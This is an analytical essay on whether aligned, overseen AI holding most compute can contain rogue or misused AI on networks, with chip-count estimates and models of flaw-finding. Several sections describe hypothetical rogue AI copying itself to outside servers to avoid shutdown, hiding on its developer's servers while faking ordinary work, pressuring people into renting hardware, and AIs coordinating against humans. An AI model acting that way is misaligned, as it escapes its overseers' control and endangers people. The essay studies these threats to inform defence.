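# Can a majority of compute contain rogue or misused AI in cyberspace?

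## The argument that a majority of compute can contain hostile AI

Some technologists and AI researchers expect well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check on the world's computer networks, largely because the well-behaved systems will run on far more hardware. This argument has no single author or standard statement. Parts of it appear in a 2019 essay on long-run influence, a magazine interview, blog posts about defensive technology and forum comment threads.

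Compute is processing capacity for training and running AI models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training takes far more compute than running one copy of the finished model, so whoever owns the hardware that trained a model can usually run a great many copies of it. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware.

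An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that wants to break into a computer looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's files. The software's maintainers fix the flaw by releasing a patch, a corrected version of the code. A vulnerability that they do not yet know about, or have not yet fixed, is a zero-day. After a patch is released, attackers can still exploit the flaw on machines that have not received it, and this delay is called the patch gap. Skill at finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because maintainers can fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them.

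Hostile AI can be rogue or misused. Rogue AI acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct it, as when an agent copies itself to outside servers to avoid being switched off. Misused AI does harm because a person or organization directs it to, as when a criminal gang uses an agent to attack a hospital's network. Misused AI can be fully obedient, so better methods for making AI obey don't stop it. Whoever directs it may also have data centers to run it on, whereas a rogue agent has to find its own hardware.

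### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following.

1. Most compute runs systems that are aligned (they do what their legitimate overseers want) and overseen. This condition is the compute majority.
2. Enough of that compute goes to defense. Most of the majority's chips will be busy writing code, answering questions or training new models. The defensive share is the fraction that their owners actually spend on security.
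3. Defense costs no more than the advantage allows. The exchange ratio, the defensive compute needed to cancel one unit of offensive compute, has to stay low enough for the majority to afford.
4. Defenders act in time. A thousand agents that arrive after an intruder has wiped the backups cannot bring them back.
5. The majority stays trustworthy. The defending systems do not work for the attacker, whether because they have hidden goals of their own or because someone has broken into them.
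6. Defenders can remove hostile agents. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again tomorrow unless someone finds its hardware and cuts it off.

The first three premises can be combined into one inequality. Let *M* be the majority's compute, *H* the hostile agents' compute, *s* the defensive share and *e* the exchange ratio. The majority has enough defensive compute when *sM* ≥ *eH*. Suppose the majority has 99 units and the hostile agents have 1. If the majority uses 1% of its compute for security, it has 0.99 units for defense, about as much as the hostile agents have. If it uses 10%, it has 9.9 units, which is enough for an exchange ratio of up to 9.9. The inequality leaves out timing, trust and removal, so they need separate premises.

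### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most general form of the argument comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". This includes things like money and hardware, which are useful for almost any later purpose.

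The name comes from a game theory proof about certain symmetric games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy. The proof doesn't show which moves are good, only that the first player need not be worse off. Christiano's assumption is likewise about which strategies exist, and it does not recommend that humans imitate a hostile AI.

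The symmetry implies that a hostile minority that starts small can be expected to stay small. Suppose the total influence in the world is fixed, an unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources, and people with aligned AI hold the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI does, each of the hundred parties expects to end up with 1% of the influence, so the people together expect to keep 99%.

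Christiano meant strategy-stealing as a premise for argument, not a claim about how the world works. When the forum commenter Wei Dai questioned the word "assumption", Christiano explained that he used it to argue that a particular AI design would turn out acceptably if strategy-stealing held. Wei Dai thought it more useful to treat strategy-stealing as a goal, worth pursuing only if achieving it secured most of what people want and was not too hard. Other forum writers have since complained that people cite the assumption as if it were a theorem.

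The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the total is fixed. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, a party can protect its share by matching its opponent's strategy. But an intruder that destroys a hospital's records may gain nothing while leaving everyone else worse off, and the majority cannot recover that loss by destroying something in return.

Christiano acknowledged that an unaligned AI may care more about the long run than most people do, so he suggested counting only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. As an invented example, if people devote a tenth of their 99 units to the long-run contest and the AI devotes its whole unit, people end up with 9.9 of the 10.9 units, or about 91% of the influence instead of 99%. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage for the AI that did not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that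 a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the future's potential value. Similarly, in the cyber version of the argument, only the share of compute that people use for defense counts against the AI.

Wei Dai's deeper objection is that an AI under human control will respect its user's mistakes, while an unaligned competitor will exploit them. One such mistake is failing to understand subtle strategies, which the user then cannot copy. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would serve what its user would want on reflection. Its goal would be something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a narrow order to start a car company. He also raised a failure that his essay had left out. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would shrink the 99% without any conflict.

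### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026), gave the argument its slogan in January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. TIME asked him about the common criticism that open-weight releases would give powerful models to people who want to misuse them, which would be a serious danger if attack turned out to be easier than defense. LeCun saw a choice between keeping the technology under wraps and spreading it so widely that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred to spread it, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI."

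The interviewer asked about a person who deliberately builds a drive to dominate into an AI, and LeCun gave the same answer. He said that whether an AI behaves badly through poor design or by intention, there will be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as there are police and armies. His two cases are close to rogue and misused AI. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many private citizens in the United States own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force.

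The interviewer thought containment required exclusive control of the dangerous tool, while LeCun thought a lead in intelligence was enough. He did not mention chips. A compute majority supports his claim to the extent that extra hardware makes the defenders smarter, or runs enough of them to compensate for any shortfall in intelligence. He also assumed that the good AIs would stay good. He told TIME that AI systems "will be subservient to us" because people set their goals.

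Compute entered the argument through forum debates about rogue agents that could copy themselves to new machines, earn money and rent servers. One participant argued that such an agent would have far less compute than the AI companies. Unless the companies slowed down, it could keep pace only by being exceptionally good at surviving on its own or at improving itself. It would also become easier to detect as it grew. Another participant thought that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate completely, since they could split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells. But he too expected the world to shut them out of most of the chip supply, and he did not claim that they could get even 5% of it. The two largely agreed that rogue agents would stay small, but disagreed about whether anyone could eliminate them.

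A related comment made the economic argument that a cat-food company that gave up cat food to conquer the world would fail. It would lose its customers to competitors that kept working on new flavors and better marketing, and police and governments, which specialize in stopping coups and start with more resources, would defeat it. On this argument, a misaligned AI firm would likewise face every other AI firm, as well as governments with their own AI. The reply was that human firms check one another because their members want different things, whereas AI firms might all run copies of a few models with the same hidden goal.

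### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also expects defense to be possible, but he puts less weight on who holds the majority of compute. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential and *acc* stands for acceleration. He argued that society should speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, and prefer those that work without a powerful central authority. As evidence from computing, he noted that anyone able to hack the owners' wallets could anonymously take hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, yet most of it had gone unstolen for more than a decade. He credited progress in security to measures such as separate security chips in phones and browsers that stop applications from reading arbitrary files on a computer.

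He differs from LeCun in a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), where his aim is technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." One of his proposals is to make the owners of equipment liable when an AI takes it over and uses it for something catastrophic. This would give every owner a reason to secure their own machines, whether or not a friendly AI was watching over them.

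Buterin applied this thinking to hostile AI most directly in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse branch, an AI system takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then.

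Buterin argues that an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will at first find many vulnerabilities. Once tools of that quality are openly available, developers will run the same search in the automatic checks before each release and fix the bugs an attacker would have found. He expects flaws to survive in programs where it is hard to specify what people want, and in less important software, where companies would rather have more features than fewer bugs. He argues that neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. He admits that this is more optimistic than the prevailing view among very capable people in cybersecurity.

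Buterin says in the essay that defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. On this view, the gap between the leader and the rest matters more than the total on each side, and a compute majority concentrated in one company would be a hazard. He therefore wants defenses that "armor the sheep" more than ones that "hunt down all the wolves", so his version depends less on removing hostile AI than LeCun's does. One forum reader objected that in *AI 2027* the best AIs belong to a single coalition. Those AIs would also be building the defensive technology, and they could build it badly or not at all.

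### Two rejections

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes considered the contest LeCun describes and expected the good side to lose in many scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He gave four reasons why powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones: offense and defense are out of balance, people do not trust the good AGIs, resources are limited, and the bad AGIs would have to be prevented from arising in the first place.

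A defending AGI might be able to stop an attack but do nothing, because its owners don't trust it enough to let it act aggressively or because the law forbids it.

Byrnes also doubted the usual remedies, such as better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society. He thought the feasible paths might come down to three extreme options: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defense system after an AGI-related catastrophe, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they do not submit to human correction. He thought it unlikely that anyone would carry them out. The last option would also give up part of what defines a compute majority, since nobody would oversee the defending AIs. Wei Dai had raised a related problem, that deferring to humans makes an aligned AI a weaker competitor.

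In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would happen if AIs coordinated to attack humanity, setting aside whether they would want to. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs with ordinary human ability could win if there were enough of them. Many earlier writers had based their answer on superintelligence.

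Karnofsky relied on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run a human-level AI. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, so the training hardware could later run many copies. The number it could run for a year is the training compute divided by the compute one copy uses in a year. For illustration, if a model took 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run, about 320 million copies could work for a year. He estimated "several hundred million", assuming that such a system appears around 2036. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more cheaply, and their population might reach billions.

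Supporters of the compute-majority argument can use the same arithmetic. If the defenders have 99 times the compute and run equally efficient models, they can run 99 times as many copies. Extra copies help whichever side they are on, so Karnofsky's argument bears more on whether the majority is aligned than on how large it is. He called the objection that many companies and governments with AI would balance one another reasonable against many horror stories. But he thought it does not help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

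In the earlier example of 99 units against 1, if a single model runs on 50 of the majority's units and shares the hostile agents' goal, the balance becomes 49 against 51 without the hostile agents acquiring any more chips.

Karnofsky also described how such AIs might avoid being switched off. They could persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, so that the hardware would officially be human property. Or they could exploit security holes in the servers of the company running them and fake ordinary work while pursuing their own plans. A census of compute would count those servers as part of the majority's share.

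### Where each objection lands

Several of these objections strike more than one premise. The table lists the premise each attacks most directly.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Wei Dai: AI that defers to human mistakes gets less influence from the same resources | 3. Defense costs no more than the advantage allows |
| Christiano: people may hand their resources to unaligned AI | 1. Most compute runs aligned systems |
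| TIME's interviewer: open-source AI leaves nobody with a monopoly on force | 1. Most compute runs aligned systems |
| Buterin: defense fails if one actor gets very far ahead | 3. Defense costs no more than the advantage allows |
| Byrnes: offense and defense are out of balance | 3. Defense costs no more than the advantage allows |
| Byrnes: resources are constrained | 2. Enough compute goes to defense |
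| Byrnes: people do not trust good AGIs | 4. Defenders act in time |
| Byrnes: bad AGIs must be prevented from arising at all | 6. Defenders can remove hostile agents |
| Karnofsky: AIs throughout the economy may coordinate against humans | 5. The majority stays trustworthy |
| Karnofsky: AIs can find human allies or hide on company servers | 6. Defenders can remove hostile agents |

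## Counting the compute each side can use

The world's total compute is the easiest quantity in the inequality to estimate because chip sales are recorded. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, estimates it from chipmakers' accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. There is much less evidence about the defensive share and the hostile agents' compute, so estimates of them rely on prices, past thefts and assumptions.

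### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It compares chips by dividing each one's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within US export controls, is about 0.15. Epoch AI therefore counts 274,454 H20s from one quarter of 2024 as 41,050 H100-equivalents. Most of the database's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

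By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (chips, for short). Some were not yet running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six.

The lower figure is also roughly the number of chips sold by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 31 million sold by mid-2026. The stock has grown since, but using 30 million keeps the arithmetic simple.

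### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. But owners often have little control over what their chips run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see.

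Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts by user. It covers five developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The last column below compares its median estimates with a running stock of 16 million.

| Developer | Chips used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
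| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

These five developers train their own models and can monitor how people use them, so their compute is the clearest candidate for compute that runs overseen models. It came to 38% of the total, well under half. Even that is a generous estimate of the share running aligned models, since it assumes every one of those chips does.

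Most of the other 62% was not hostile either, and ran recommender systems, image generators, smaller companies' models and open-weight models for paying customers. A chip that ranks photographs helps neither side. Supporters of the compute-majority argument can fairly call such chips a reserve, because their owners could load a defensive model onto them. Critics can answer that a reserve doesn't satisfy the first premise, which is about what most compute is running now.

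The share of compute under direct oversight may be growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Most compute would then be under direct oversight, but two companies would control it, and Buterin regards that kind of concentration as a hazard.

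### The defensive share

Epoch AI's estimates divide compute by company, and sometimes by purpose, but have no category for security. Security work also has no clear boundary. A coding agent that fixes a vulnerability while adding a feature is doing some defense, and so is a researcher who trains a model to spot intrusions.

Running 1% of 30 million chips, or 300,000, for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $5.3 billion. A 10% share would cost about $53 billion, slightly more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on all its compute in 2026. Even a 1% share would therefore be a large security program, and the true share could be lower.

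If the majority uses 1% of its compute for security, its 99-to-1 advantage in the earlier example shrinks to about 1 to 1. Out of a stock of 30 million chips, the hostile agents have 300,000 and use them all to attack, while the majority uses 297,000 of its 29.7 million for security.

Assuming that hostile agents use all their compute for attack favors the attackers. A rogue agent that rents its hardware has to earn the rent, find new hosts, and hide from investigators. If these tasks take half its compute, the ratio improves to about 2 to 1 in the defenders' favor. A criminal gang that pays with money it already has can use more of its compute for attack.

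### Raising the share in an emergency

Defenders could use 1% of their compute in quiet times and far more during an attack. But they have few idle chips, so extra defense would have to displace other work. Epoch AI described supply as tight in May 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

Research is the easiest work to displace. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, which is running finished models for users. The research half came to about 870,000 chips at the end of the year. If the other four developers had the same split, which is only an assumption, the five could have freed about 3 million chips, or 19% of the running stock, without reducing service to customers. Engineers can save a training run partway through and resume it later, so the main loss would be time. That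 loss could still set a company back against its rivals, so one that doubts the threat or expects its competitors to carry on may be slow to pause its research.

A larger shift would affect customers. If everyone raised the defensive share from 1% to 10% and cut all other uses equally, those uses would fall from 99% of the majority's compute to 90%, a loss of about 9%. At $2 per chip-hour, the displaced capacity would be worth about $130 million a day, or a little under $1 billion a week. That is small compared with the damage a successful attack on a bank network or power grid might do. At a 50% share, customers would lose almost half of their service, including some hospitals and software companies using the same models to repair damage from the same attack.

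Contracts would also limit how much of the reserve could be reassigned. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to reassign that compute. Counting those servers would raise Anthropic's total compute by about a quarter. Cloud companies cannot simply take back chips that a customer has rented for the year. Within hours, developers could probably redirect only the compute they already control, and they would still need permission to work on other people's machines.

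### What hostile agents could rent

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. That sum is a useful high-end estimate of how much money one crime could raise to pay for compute. A chip rented at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, so $1.5 billion would rent about 86,000 chips for a year.

The $2 price is about what large buyers paid in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If its stock grew steadily from 386,000 chips to 1.74 million, it averaged about 900,000 chips and paid about $2 per chip-hour. If the price rose 30%, to $2.60, the thieves could rent about 66,000 chips. Large deals can cost more. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 chips, and part of its successor. At that rate,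 a tenth of the money would rent somewhat more than 30,000 chips.

Of 30 million chips, 86,000 is about 0.3% and 66,000 is about 0.2%. But the purchase would match the largest AI data center in the world in August 2024, which had about 80,000 chips according to Epoch AI, and would approach the 103,000 that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023.

Spreading the money over a year also overstates the defenders' advantage. The same $1.5 billion would rent about a million chips for one month, nearly as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. No seller has a million spare chips, and an order of that size would attract attention. But a group that could get even a quarter of them would have 250,000 chips when it attacked, close to the number the majority would have for defense if it used 1% of its compute for that purpose. All these figures assume that the thieves could spend every stolen dollar,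 but launderers charge fees and investigators freeze some of the funds.

Small purchases are much easier to hide. In the forum debates about self-copying agents, one participant mentioned renting three servers with eight H100 chips each the week before, without any identity check. Another estimated that twenty such servers could jointly run a model with 10 trillion parameters over an ordinary data-center network. The model would take up 10 terabytes and use a quarter of its parameters for each token, the fragment of text that models process. Each server would pass about 32 kilobytes per token to the next, so a link carrying a gigabyte a second would allow at most 30,000 tokens a second, and perhaps 15,000 in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, the 160 chips would cost about $2.8 million a year.

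A hostile group can therefore run a strong model on 0.0005% of the world's chips. A majority of compute limits how many copies the group can run, but does little to stop it from running the model.

### What they could buy or steal

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can change hands despite a government's efforts to stop them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of all the chips sold by then, and nearly eight times as many as the Bybit money would rent. The buyers presumably wanted the chips for ordinary AI work, so this compute shouldn't be counted as hostile by default. A rogue agent would have a harder time than a smuggling business, since it would need people to take delivery of the machines and plug them in.

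Thieves can get compute without installing hardware by stealing cloud accounts. The number of chips a thief controls at any moment is the number of accounts stolen per day, times the days each lasts, times the chips each provides. For example, a hypothetical gang that steals 50 accounts a day, each lasting three days and providing 64 chips, would control 9,600 chips at a time, or about 0.03% of the stock. Each victim's bill would rise by about $3,000 a day, which is why the accounts don't last. Stolen chips must also be subtracted from the majority's total, though at this scale the difference is negligible.

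Some misusers don't need their own chips, because they can open an account with an AI company and use its model. A census would count that compute as the majority's, but whether it counts as overseen depends on how well the company notices what they are doing.

Epoch AI's database doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, and many gamers own cards that can run AI models. Suppose a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by an outsider, captured a million of these cards, and each did a fifth of an H100's work. Together they would equal 200,000 H100s, more than twice the Bybit figure. Both inputs are invented, and the total overstates how well the botnet could run large models, which need fast connections between chips. A card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the 10-terabyte model would need a chain of more than 400. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits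 a second can pass on data for fewer than 80 tokens a second, which limits the output of the whole chain. The same cards should manage thousands of tokens a second if operations were the only limit. Home computers suit smaller models that fit on one card or a few.

The table shows how many defensive chips the majority would have for each hostile chip, at three defensive shares and a world stock of 30 million chips.

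| Hostile compute | Share 0.1% | Share 1% | Share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 chips (Bybit money at $2.60 an hour) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 86,000 chips (Bybit money at $2 an hour) | 0.3 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 300,000 chips (1% of the stock) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 660,000 chips (as many as smugglers moved to China) | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |

Each entry is also the highest exchange ratio at which the majority could counter the attacker. At a 1% share, it could counter a Bybit-sized attacker if defense took up to about three and a half times as much compute as attack.

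### Work per chip

The table treats every chip as equally useful, but newer chips run agents better than their operations per second suggest. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as productive for this purpose. Large buyers hold most of the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that two recent Nvidia models, the GB200 and GB300, already made up roughly 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. An attacker who collects old or scattered hardware will do less with it than its share of compute suggests, but one who rents from a good cloud company gets the same chips as everyone else.

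The model matters more. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The cost of running a model that reaches a fixed performance milestone has also fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the milestone, according to Epoch AI.

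These two findings give a rough value for the defenders' lead. If costs fall ninefold in a year, they fall by a factor of 9<sup>6.5/12</sup>, or about 3.3, in six and a half months. If they fall 900-fold, the factor is about 40. This factor, *q*, is how many times as much work a defender's chip does as an attacker's, so the condition becomes *qsM* ≥ *eH*. In the central example, where the two sides had equal numbers of chips, a *q* of 3.3 gives the defenders a little over three times the attackers' effective compute.

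These values of *q* are probably too high for many tasks. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which attackers can rent too, and some of the milestones did not involve hacking. A single average also hides large differences between tasks. An older model may fail at the hardest tasks no matter how much compute it uses, but it is good enough for others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backward from published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. The defenders' better models would have helped against the Firefox attacks only if someone had used them to shorten the patch gap.

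Defenders also don't always use the best model they could. AI companies keep some of their strongest models in-house or limit them to selected customers, so a hospital may be relying on a cheaper model while the one that could protect it is used for research. A rogue agent can also have a better model than the defenders. If it is a copy of an unreleased model a year ahead of what most defenders run, a ninefold yearly fall in costs makes *q* about one ninth, and 300,000 defensive chips do the work of about 33,000.

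Against a Bybit-sized attacker with 86,000 chips, the majority has about a third of the attacker's effective compute if its defensive share is 0.1% and the models are equal, and about 140 times the attacker's if the share is 1% and *q* is 40. Uncertainty about the number of chips in the world contributes very little to that gap. Raising the defensive share from 0.1% to 1% helps as much as multiplying the majority's chips by ten, which would take almost two and a half years at the recent rate of growth.

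## Finding software flaws before the attacker does

Defenders with a majority of compute can protect software by finding its vulnerabilities before an attacker does. The exchange ratio for this defense is how much searching defenders must do per unit of the attacker's searching to keep the attacker's expected number of zero-days below a chosen level. Defenders have to find the particular flaws that the attacker finds, not just more flaws than the attacker, and in a large program that can take far more work.

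### Anderson's million bugs

In Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an attacker named Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and a defender named Brian tries to stop him. Anderson supposes that the computer runs a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

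Paddy should find one bug in his first year, since 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1. Brian tests 10,000 times as much and finds about 10,000 bugs. But those are 1% of the million bugs, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%.

Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, each ten times what his inputs imply. He also writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years. By then Brian has tested for 100 million hours, a tenth of the average time a given bug takes to surface, so his chance of having found it is still only about 9.5%. Correcting these errors strengthens Anderson's case.

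Brian needs about 690 million hours of testing for an even chance of having found Paddy's bug, or 690,000 times as many hours as Paddy. A majority with 99 times the attacker's compute would fall far short of that. But the ratio is so high mainly because Paddy tests for only 1,000 hours. If he recruits enough friends to test for a million hours, he finds about 1,000 bugs, and Brian still finds about half of them in 690 million hours. The ratio falls to 690, although Paddy now has about 500 bugs that Brian has missed.

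Anderson considered three possible solutions. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100 volunteers to find a useful one, but Brian would be no more likely to have found it too. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) eliminates a whole class of memory errors. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for someone to find all its bugs. Anderson did not expect this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and software companies want to attract developers.

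### When both sides search more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any attacker investment *A* and defender investment *D*. Success can mean territory captured, missiles that get through or, in their cyber model, zero-days acquired.

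Garfinkel and Dafoe measured the balance by dividing the defender's investment, *D*, by the smallest attacker's investment, *A*, that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. The exchange ratio for searching is the same quantity. Some earlier writers treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of offense just offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million must offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let it change with the amount invested. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so finishing the wall doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection.

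Their cyber model has *N* vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them. If *A* and *D* are both no larger than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days. With ten vulnerabilities and two units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 1.6. With five units each, the figure rises to 2.5. With eight it is back to 1.6, and with ten it is zero, because the defender has found everything.

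Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but as the defender finds more of them, fewer are left that only the attacker could discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. It doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. They doubted that a warship could ever surround itself with enough interceptor missiles to stop every attack, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

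### A pool of 1,000 flaws

Unlike the searchers in that model, real searchers sometimes find the same flaw twice, and they waste more effort on repeats as fewer undiscovered flaws remain. A slightly different model accounts for this.

Suppose a program has *N* equally hard flaws. Choose the unit of effort so that a searcher comes across any given flaw once per unit on average. A searcher who puts in effort *x* then misses that flaw with probability *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> and finds it with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. A defender who works *r* times as hard misses it with probability *e*<sup>−*rx*</sup>. If the two searches are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

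*N*(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)*e*<sup>−*rx*</sup>.

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws.

| Attacker's effort *x* | Flaws the attacker finds | Defender has missed, *r* = 1 | Defender has missed, *r* = 10 | Defender has missed, *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 86 | 35 | under 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 503 | 250 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
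| 3 | 950 | 47 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 7 | 999 | 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When both sides have searched very little, a hundredfold advantage barely helps the defender, who has probably missed any flaw the attacker finds. This was Brian's problem. As both sides search more, the attacker's stock rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. The peak is at *x* = ln(1 + 1/*r*), where the stock is *N*/(*r* + 1) × (*r*/(*r* + 1))<sup>*r*</sup>. For 1,000 flaws, that is 250 at *r* = 1, about 35 at *r* = 10 and about 4 at *r* = 100. When *r* is large, the peak is roughly 0.37*N*/*r*, so a tenfold increase in the defender's advantage cuts the attacker's peak stock about tenfold.

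The attacker's stock peaks when the defender has found half the flaws if *r* = 1, and just over 60% if *r* is 10 or 100. So whatever the defender's advantage, the stock starts to fall once the defender has found between half and two thirds of the flaws.

The same formula gives the exchange ratio. Suppose the defenders want the attacker to hold fewer than one zero-day on average.

| Flaws the attacker finds, of 1,000 | Attacker's effort | Defensive effort needed | Exchange ratio |
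|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 230 |
| 95 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 632 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| nearly all | 10 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

The attacker's effort grows a thousandfold down the table, while the defensive effort needed only triples. Most of the defensive effort goes into one thorough search, which defenders need even against a weak attacker. The ratio of defensive to attacking effort is therefore very unfavorable against someone like Paddy and very favorable against a large opponent. This is encouraging for a compute majority, which can run a large search more easily than anyone else can, but being 99 times larger helps only if it carries out the search.

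The Bybit-sized attacker from the previous section faced 3.5 defensive chips for each of its own at a 1% defensive share, and 35 at a 10% share. If both sides used all these chips to search this one program with equally good models, the attacker's stock of flaws would peak at about 92 at the 1% share and 10 at the 10% share.

### Hard flaws, new code and slow repairs

The model makes four assumptions, none of them quite true: all flaws are equally hard to find, the two searches are independent, nobody adds new code, and every flaw a defender finds disappears at once.

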